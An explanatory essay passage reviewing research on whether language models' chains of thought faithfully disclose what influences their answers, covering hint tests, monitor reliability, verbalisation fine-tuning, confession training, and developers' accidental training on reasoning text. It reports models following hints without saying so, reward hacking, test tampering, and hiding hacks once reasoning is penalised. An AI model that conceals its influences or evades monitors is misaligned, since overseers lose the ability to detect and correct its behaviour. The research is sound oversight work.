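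Two further tests checked whether the model was using the text in hidden ways. Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, so the model was probably not storing information in its choice of words. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, which suggested that the model was not using the extra length for calculations it didn't write down. The second result no longer holds for many models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), adding the numbers from 1 to 100, with no reasoning, raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on an arithmetic task from 51.0% to 61.7%.

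### Hints and reasoning models

Chua and Evans compared newer reasoning models, which learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, with their ordinary counterparts. When the professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, did so 7% of the time. A description counted only if it suggested that the model would otherwise have answered differently.

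The advantage varied with the type of cue. When a black square marked the correct option in worked examples and then a possibly wrong option in the real question, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the square's influence 25% of the time. When the cue was a user replying that the answer seemed wrong and asking whether the model was sure, no model disclosed the cue's influence much more than 0% of the time.

The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). It used questions from MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It had six types of hint:

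- an opinion about the answer
- an earlier answer attributed to the model itself
- a visual marker beside the hinted option
- question metadata that contained the answer
- leaked code from the program that would grade the answer
- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

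Chen and colleagues also found that further reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers raised disclosure modestly at first, but the gains levelled off. In other experiments, the hint gave the model a way to earn reward without solving the task. Training made the model use such hints more, but the model mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

The second result is more worrying for anyone who oversees training. An exam hint appears once, in the prompt, but here the model had learned during training to exploit the clue, as an image classifier learns to use a copyright tag. Someone reading its reasoning would have learned almost nothing about this habit, so a model that uses a clue more doesn't necessarily disclose it more.

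### Newer models and different judges

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions with and without six types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. The rate at which models disclosed the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

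| Hint | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The metadata contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access revealed this answer | 79.4% |

Models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that involved social pressure. A rough keyword search found references to the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who read only the answer would usually not learn of the hint.

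DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, compared with 39% in the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, and a different language model judged the responses. A further replication, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, suggests that the score depends heavily on the judge. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, gave DeepSeek-R1 a score close to the original 39%, while Claude Opus 4.8 found much more disclosure in the same responses.

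One disputed case concerned a competent 87-year-old patient who refused insulin. The model reasoned at length in favour of respecting her refusal, but then gave the hinted answer, which was to seek a court order. Opus 4.8 counted this as disclosure, but Claude 3 Opus did not. The replication also found that DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints far less often than in the original study, but found no explanation for the difference.

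An AI research system at Redwood Research ran this replication, and people designed nearly all the experiments. The replication covered 30 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and several versions of Gemini. Anthropic wrote that it had stopped relying on the test because recent models rarely used the hints. In the replication, every model still followed hints, although less often when the hints were wrong. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely disclosed them. However, OpenAI, Google and, for its newest models, Anthropic provide only summaries of the reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned hints that the summaries omit.

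All 30 models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Some of that gap arose because models would sometimes have found the correct answer on a second attempt without the hint. Removing the questions that a model ever got right without a hint reduced the gap to 19 points. The remaining gap may partly exist because a correct hint can lead a model to a sound argument that no longer needs the hint.

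Influences on a model's answer can be harder to detect outside exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on everyday choices, such as which flight to book. Some prompts included a passing remark, for instance that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices. Another model read the reasoning and knew which remark to look for, but it detected the influence in only 16% of the cases where the choice had changed.

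Instructions that a developer might add to reduce bias, such as to concentrate on practical factors, lowered detection to as little as 5%, but the remarks still affected the choices. Correcting the explanation failed here because the stated reasons improved while the behaviour stayed much the same. The same had happened with the classifiers trained to hide their reliance on gender, whose gradients showed less of that reliance although it remained.

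Gema and colleagues tested hints about a user's preferences on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They counted an answer only if the model had taken no firm position on the same question without the hint. Every model was less likely to say it was tailoring its answer when the preference came from a tool, such as a search of the user's email, than when the identical text was in the user's message. Models also disclosed this less when they had to infer the preference from raw messages instead of reading a summary. Since AI agents get much of their information in these ways, tests that put a plain sentence in the prompt probably overstate how much agents disclose.

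*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and changed its reasoning to support each answer.

### Does silence make the reasoning unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that an explanation can leave something out and still be accurate about the rest. They distinguish incomplete reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what the model did. The hint test counts both as failures. In their experiments, it flagged at least 80% of the relevant responses from three small models. When they replaced the flagged reasoning with dots, many of the answers changed, up to 60% in one setting. In those cases the model had used its reasoning,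 even though the reasoning did not mention the hint.

They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the text. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the ordinary reasoning and cₕ the reasoning that the model writes after seeing the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then on average over the questions

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

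Suppose p is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the altered reasoning, 0.40 with the hint alone, and 0.35 with the altered reasoning alone. The direct effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and the indirect effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's opinion had a clear indirect effect on all three small models, even where the written reasoning did not mention the professor.

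This is good evidence that such reasoning affects the answer, so correcting the text could change the answer too, as in the explain-then-predict designs where the explanation mattered. But it doesn't help a reader discover why the model wrote that text. If the professor's opinion leads the model to argue that the Hohokam grew maize, and the argument then leads to "Hohokam", a reader can see how the argument supports the answer but not that the professor's opinion prompted the argument.

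Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would disclose the hint:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where n is now the number of responses that gave the hinted answer, c is the number of those that disclosed the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n. For one model and the professor hint, this reached nearly 90% with 16 responses. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But if only 13 of 100 responses disclose a hint, a random 16 of them will include at least one disclosure 91% of the time. Someone who reads a single response would still miss the hint in seven cases out of eight.

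For hints in metadata or black squares, extra samples hardly helped the small models. The judge in these experiments found only 31% of the real disclosures, and only 36% of the disclosures it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests that altered the reasoning or the model, using only responses that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

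Another reply is that researchers have mostly tested hints that a model can use without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that reasoning should be more informative when a model has to work through a problem in text to reach its answer. On this view, the professor's opinion is a poor test because a model can read "the answer is B" and use it without any written steps. METR likewise treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a report of everything the model considered.

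METR tested this on three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B) using 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some clues stated the answer, while others required a calculation, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002. To find out which clues needed written work, the researchers asked each model to solve them without reasoning. They tested each model only on clues it could solve reliably when allowed to reason.

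They then judged the reasoning by two standards. The strict one required the model to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepted reasoning that showed every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning passes the relaxed standard but fails the strict one, because the model invents a dream instead of acknowledging the clue.

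Models were unreliable by the strict standard, even with difficult clues. By the relaxed standard, the researchers found only three possible failures in 21,272 runs where the clue required written reasoning, because the models did the calculation in readable text.

METR also tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue at all. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the reasoning, but not the prompt with the clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written work, because the reasoning did not look like a real solution to a hard problem. A reader can therefore detect that a model used a clue even when the model does not disclose it.

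These figures probably overstate how well the method works. METR instructed the models to use the clues because the models often ignored them otherwise, and this instruction led to some odd reasoning. The runs without clues also came from easier problems and different prompts, so the detector may have detected those differences. METR says its results do not establish how reliable such monitoring would be in real use.

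In a more natural test of the argument, Duzan and Cooper Stickland replaced the remark about an airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. One fact might link the airline to a parent group, another the group to a contractor, and a third might state that the contractor had withheld overtime pay. They checked that models could not connect the facts without written reasoning. Detection rose from 12% to 51%, so the argument is partly right, but the monitor still missed about half the cases.

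The two studies' results probably differ because the models needed written reasoning for different things. In METR's experiment, working out the clue produced the answer, so the steps the model wrote also showed the clue's influence. In the airline experiment, the model needed to write out its reasoning to discover the link with the contractor, but not to let that link decide the booking. Written reasoning can therefore show what a model found out without showing how much the finding affected its decision.

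Many of the influences people worry about require no step-by-step reasoning. METR's examples include taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a job application, and telling users what they want to hear. In such cases the reasoning may add little to what a reader could learn from the answer. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna estimate how far responses were tailored to a user's preference. Its accuracy score was between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the reasoning raised the score by no more than 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool.

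### Hints and decoy squares compared

| | Decoy MNIST | Hint test |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers plant | A grey square whose shade matches the digit in every training image | A cue in the prompt that points to one answer |
| What counts as reliance | Accuracy falls when the shades are random | The answer to the same question moves to the hinted option |
| What the explanation could show | Highlighting on the square | A statement that the hint affected the answer |

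The image classifier learned to use the square during training, whereas most hint tests examine a tendency the model already has. Training can't have taught the model to rely on that particular professor. The closer parallel is the experiment in which Chen and colleagues rewarded models for exploiting a clue. The models disclosed their use of the clue least often in that experiment.

A grey square is useless by design once its shade is random, but a hint can be reasonable to consider. An expert's opinion, for example, is evidence about the answer. The model's fault is then that it uses the opinion without saying so, and removing the opinion's influence might make the model less accurate. Leaked grading code is more like the square, because it predicts which answer will be marked correct but has nothing to do with the question's subject.

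In one respect, the hint test measures reliance better than the fall in accuracy on Decoy MNIST, which describes the whole test set. The hint test can identify the individual questions on which the hint changed the answer. But two answers to the same question can also differ by chance, so the test depends heavily on re-asking the question without the hint.

Heat maps and chains of thought differ most in what an omission means. A heat map gives every pixel a value, so a low value on the square implies that the square hardly mattered, and researchers can test that by changing the square's shade. A chain of thought has no entry for each part of the prompt, so a missing hint could mean that the model ignored it, used it without mentioning it, or had too many other things to mention. Computed explanations can also miss a confounder, as LIME did with the flower measurements in Iris-Cancer, but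 there the researchers could apply a second explainer to the same model and prediction, whereas asking a language model to explain itself again only produces more text of the same kind.

This affects what a person can correct. Someone who sees a highlighted square can mark it as irrelevant, even without knowing why the classifier uses it. A reader of the written reasoning can correct the claim that the Hohokam were the temple-mound builders, but has no reason to look for a planted hint from a professor.

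## Rewarding reasoning text, penalising it or leaving it alone

If readers have no reason to look for a hint that the reasoning omits, developers could train the model to mention it by rewarding the reasoning text itself. Many researchers advise against this because the text is useful partly as a record that nobody has trained to look good. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* warns that penalising reasoning that reveals misconduct can stop the model from mentioning the misconduct without stopping the misconduct itself. The same post describes earlier evidence on whether reinforcement learning harms the reasoning as inconsistent. The effect depends largely on what is rewarded, and developers have tried several approaches besides penalties.

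### Keeping reward off the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue for protecting the text. The paper has about 40 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Training that rewards only the final answer shapes the reasoning indirectly, according to whether the text helps to reach a rewarded answer. In this respect the text resembles a model's activations, and both can contain things that have been trained out of the answers, such as an intention to cheat. Examples in the paper include models that wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and one that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

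On hard tasks, a model may have to write its reasoning down. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each word through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only up the stack, so a result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a word and then reads it. A long series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning without needing to, and training could remove this tendency.

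*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, gives evidence that unrewarded reasoning text is useful. GPT-4o monitored a stronger model during training on coding tasks, and it detected reward hacking much more often when it could read the model's reasoning than when it had only the model's actions and outputs.

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how far a reader can rely on a model's reasoning text, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train the model and whether to release it. If the text becomes less informative during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They do not propose a ban on rewarding reasoning, and they agree that a developer could reasonably accept slightly less informative text in return for a large improvement in the model's behaviour.

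Training can put pressure on the reasoning text even when it doesn't reward that text directly. The same weights usually produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the model to give answers that look good can also change its reasoning. If human raters see the reasoning, it may influence their ratings of the answers. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes a project that rewarded only a model's actions during reinforcement learning to limit this pressure, though it had already put some pressure on the reasoning in an earlier stage, when the model learned from examples.

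Unrewarded reasoning text can also omit important information. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter model biased rules for approving loans, such as accepting every Canadian applicant. The model came to base its decisions entirely on attributes such as nationality or gender, but its reasoning rarely mentioned them. A model can check nationality without writing out any steps, so Korbak and colleagues' argument about hard tasks gives no reason to expect a mention. Leaving the text unrewarded avoids one cause of omission, but it doesn't train the model to disclose what it relies on.

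### Training models to admit an influence

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a model to disclose influences before reinforcement learning could teach it to exploit them. They call the method verbalisation fine-tuning. It uses planted hints to make its training examples:

1. Ask a question with and without a hint, and find cases where the hint changed the answer but the reasoning did not mention it.
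2. Take the reasoning the model wrote without the hint. Have a stronger model edit it as little as possible, so that it reaches the hinted answer and says that the hint is the reason.
3. Train the original model to imitate the edited text.

Where the hint had not changed the answer, the model learned to imitate its ordinary reasoning, with no admission of using the hint. This correction of the model's explanations has unusually good support, because the researchers had seen the answer change with the hint and did not have to judge whether the reasoning sounded right. However, it corrects only the explanation, and the edited example still ends in the wrong answer.

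The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, on two kinds of hint. They then ran reinforcement learning with a deliberately faulty reward. In 90% of the questions, a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the model earned the reward by giving that answer. They compared the result with an untreated model and with one they had first trained to ignore hints. The table covers the five kinds of hint left out of the first stage. "Undisclosed use" is the share of all responses in which the model followed a hint without saying so.

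| Training before reinforcement learning | Disclosure rate before | Disclosure rate after | Undisclosed use before | Undisclosed use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| To ignore hints | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| To admit hints | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

Training the model to ignore hints worked better at first, but the effect did not last once following them was rewarded. All three models ended up following hints at least 99% of the time. Verbalisation fine-tuning did not prevent this, but it made the behaviour visible in the reasoning text. Disclosure even rose during reinforcement learning, although the reward depended only on the answers. A model that already mentions hints can learn to exploit them through the text, and dropping the admission would not increase its reward.

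The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that follows every hint can be right by always admitting to one. A better test is balanced accuracy, the average of the disclosure rate and the share of unaffected answers that contain no false admission. A model that always admits to a hint scores 50%. The trained model began at 68%, rose to 77% during reinforcement learning and fell to 57% near the end, when it was admitting to a hint almost every time. The results from the middle of training are therefore better evidence than those from the end that the model's admissions are linked to the hints' influence on its answers.

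The admissions also became less informative. Early ones often named the answer the model would otherwise have favoured. Later ones were more like "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", which leaves open whether the hint affected the answer. Accuracy on questions without hints fell from 73% to 70% after the first stage and to 63% after reinforcement learning, but the untreated model's accuracy also fell, to 65%.

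In another run, the researchers left three kinds of hint out of both stages. Undisclosed use of these hints was 15%, compared with 63% for the untreated model. This is encouraging, but all the hints were fairly similar, and the judge always knew which one to look for. Turpin and colleagues also warn that on harder tasks, a model that discusses loopholes in its reasoning might find some it would otherwise have missed.

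A newer method needs no planted hints. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. In information theory, the information that reasoning c adds about an output y, given the prompt x, is the average of

log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x).

If an output has a probability of 0.30 given the prompt alone and 0.90 given the prompt and the reasoning, the difference in log probability is 1.10. If the probability is 0.90 either way, the difference is zero, because the reasoning makes the output no easier to predict. Nobody has to label the text and no monitor scores it, so the training does not favour text that looks innocent.

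They tested the method on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less useful to a monitor, for example by compressing it. The reasoning became more useful in all three. In models without this damage, monitors got better at predicting unsafe responses from the reasoning, and the final answer depended more on the reasoning.

However, the objective doesn't require the text to reveal the cause of an answer. An argument for "Hohokam" makes that answer easy to predict even if it never mentions the professor. The paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, leaves open how well the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion, particularly as models get better at working without written reasoning.

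### A separate report after the answer

OpenAI has also tried leaving the reasoning alone and rewarding honesty in a separate text. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues had a model answer a request and then write a confession about whether it had complied with its instructions. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer.

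Separating the rewards matters because the model then loses no reward by confessing. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for passing a programming test by tampering with it. If it lost that reward by admitting this, training would discourage admissions. With separate rewards, the model keeps the 1 for the answer and receives another 1 for an honest confession, but nothing extra for a denial. The tampering is still rewarded, so the developer has to use the confession to find and fix the faulty test.

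The researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on situations that tempt models to invent facts, ignore instructions, scheme or exploit a reward. When the main answer concealed a failing, the model often confessed to it. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, so the model probably had much of this tendency already.

A confession comes after the answer, so it is a form of predict-then-explain and cannot correct the answer it describes. Confessions are better suited to questions that a judge can often check, such as whether a model edited a file or skipped a step. It would be much harder to check whether an applicant's gender affected a loan decision, and the model may be unable to give an accurate account of that. If the judge wrongly accepts a plausible denial, training rewards the model for it.

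### Rewarding readable text

DeepSeek directly rewards one property of the reasoning, its language. The reward used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not depend on the content of its reasoning, and according to *DeepSeek-R1* the text was hard to read and mixed languages. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a more conversational style. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that these included some of R1-Zero's own reasoning, which human annotators had corrected. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek then added a reward for consistent language, equal to the share of words in the target language. If the question is in English and 150 of the 200 words of reasoning are too, this reward is 0.75.

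*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's report that the reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance", which the company accepted because people preferred the more readable text. This drop suggests that the mixed-language text had been helping the model somewhat, though a second training objective can lower performance for other reasons.

A reward based on a count of English words is a much narrower pressure than a reward for good reasoning, and it gives the model no reason to leave out a hint. But the count doesn't measure whether the text is complete or true. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the professor's influence more often than not in Chua and Evans's test, so a language reward is compatible with a fair amount of disclosure. Nobody can tell whether the reward increased or reduced disclosure without running the same test on a copy trained without it.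 The effect of the annotators' corrections is harder to assess, because people who tidy reasoning for readability may also remove false starts or doubts that would be useful to a monitor.

### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to avoid applying reward to reasoning text, but both have done so by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's disclosures. A technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed chains of thought in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes near the end of its training, and a miscommunication had exposed some in the earlier Opus 4.

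OpenAI built a system to automatically detect training that grades a model's reasoning, ran it on past models, and found that it had accidentally done this itself. In some training runs, the language models that graded responses could also see the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses in at least part of the training. OpenAI concluded that the effect on the reasoning text was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence.

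One part of that evidence is that graders gave similar rewards with and without access to the reasoning. The other is a score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper. A monitor reads the reasoning and tries to detect a particular behaviour, and the score is

true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that catches 90% of the cases and correctly clears 80% of the rest scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. This score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

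Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the mistake had caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the graded responses, and the grader marked it down only then, this would affect 0.0015% of all responses (the review mistakenly says 0.015%). The average score might not change, yet the model could learn never to mention the goal. Such small fractions matter because the training runs are so large. On Redwood Research's rough guess of ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for the whole run, even 0.015% would be 1.5 billion tokens. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at about 3%.

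Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a run in which training did put pressure on the reasoning text (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks at the end. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the visibility of the reasoning, so the pressure on the text is the most likely cause. This was a single small run that did not contribute to any released model.

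Outsiders can now check some of these measurements because in April 2026 OpenAI released most of the datasets behind its score and the code to compute it (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easier check, a prompt with which any capable language model can rate whether reasoning is legible and whether it covers the steps needed to reach the answer. Both ratings are based only on the text, so they could not reveal a hint that the text leaves out.

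Publication is also becoming partly a legal matter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that the European Union's code of practice calls for the evaluations that Korbak and colleagues wanted published to be filed with the EU's AI Office. The article was prompted by a dispute over OpenAI's Astra, which appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models.

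### The arguments for and against

Zvi Mowshowitz makes the bluntest case against training on reasoning. *The Most Forbidden Technique* says that developers should train on the output and never on the method they use to detect misbehaviour. If a developer trains on the reasoning text and then sees less cheating in it, they cannot tell from the text whether the model cheats less or only mentions it less. In Google's small run, for example, the text improved while the behaviour apparently got worse.

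The best argument for training on reasoning text is that it may become less informative even if developers leave it alone. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability at OpenAI: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they can control what their reasoning looks like. Models that predict text better, and some with changed architectures, were better at unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect but expect monitoring to get harder as models become more capable. AISI reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in its tests. If the text is losing information anyway, developers gain less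 by refusing to train on it, and Bakker and Anwar's results suggest that training can restore some of what is lost.

Training on reasoning might also improve behaviour enough to justify a loss of information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends protecting the reasoning text but concedes that future research may favour process supervision even if it makes models harder to monitor. DeepSeek's grading of whole proofs is one case where judging only the final answer was not enough.

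These arguments are partly about different rewards. A penalty for suspicious reasoning encourages a model to omit things, whereas a reward for disclosure or informative text does not, at least not directly. Mowshowitz's objection is therefore strong against penalties and weaker against verbalisation fine-tuning. It still applies to fine-tuning because a model trained to admit using hints could learn to produce text that looks like an admission wherever that earns approval, which would make its reasoning less reliable as evidence. For now, it seems sensible by default to avoid penalising the reasoning of released models and to test rewards for disclosure on research models.

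An experiment could separate the two positions by training several copies of the same model. One copy would get no reward on its reasoning, and the others would get a penalty, a reward for disclosure or a reward for informative text. The researchers would have to measure misconduct from actions alone, so that the text could not influence the count. They would also need influences that none of the training had covered. The possible results have different meanings:

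| Misconduct in actions | Mentions of it, as a share of cases | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | The model behaves better and the text is as informative as before |
| Unchanged | Falls | The text conceals more |
| Unchanged | Rises | The text is more informative, but the behaviour still needs fixing |

The case for training on reasoning would be much stronger if disclosure rose for influences left out of that training, false admissions stayed rare, and both results lasted through a long period of ordinary reinforcement learning. If disclosure rose only for the trained influences, or faded as the model improved, the case against would be stronger. Turpin and colleagues' experiment includes most of these conditions and measurements, but its model had 8 billion parameters and its hints were similar to one another. OpenAI's repeated training of GPT-5.4 Instant is closer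 to the right scale, but it tested an accidental exposure that hardly affected the rewards, and its score could miss the rarest and most important admissions.
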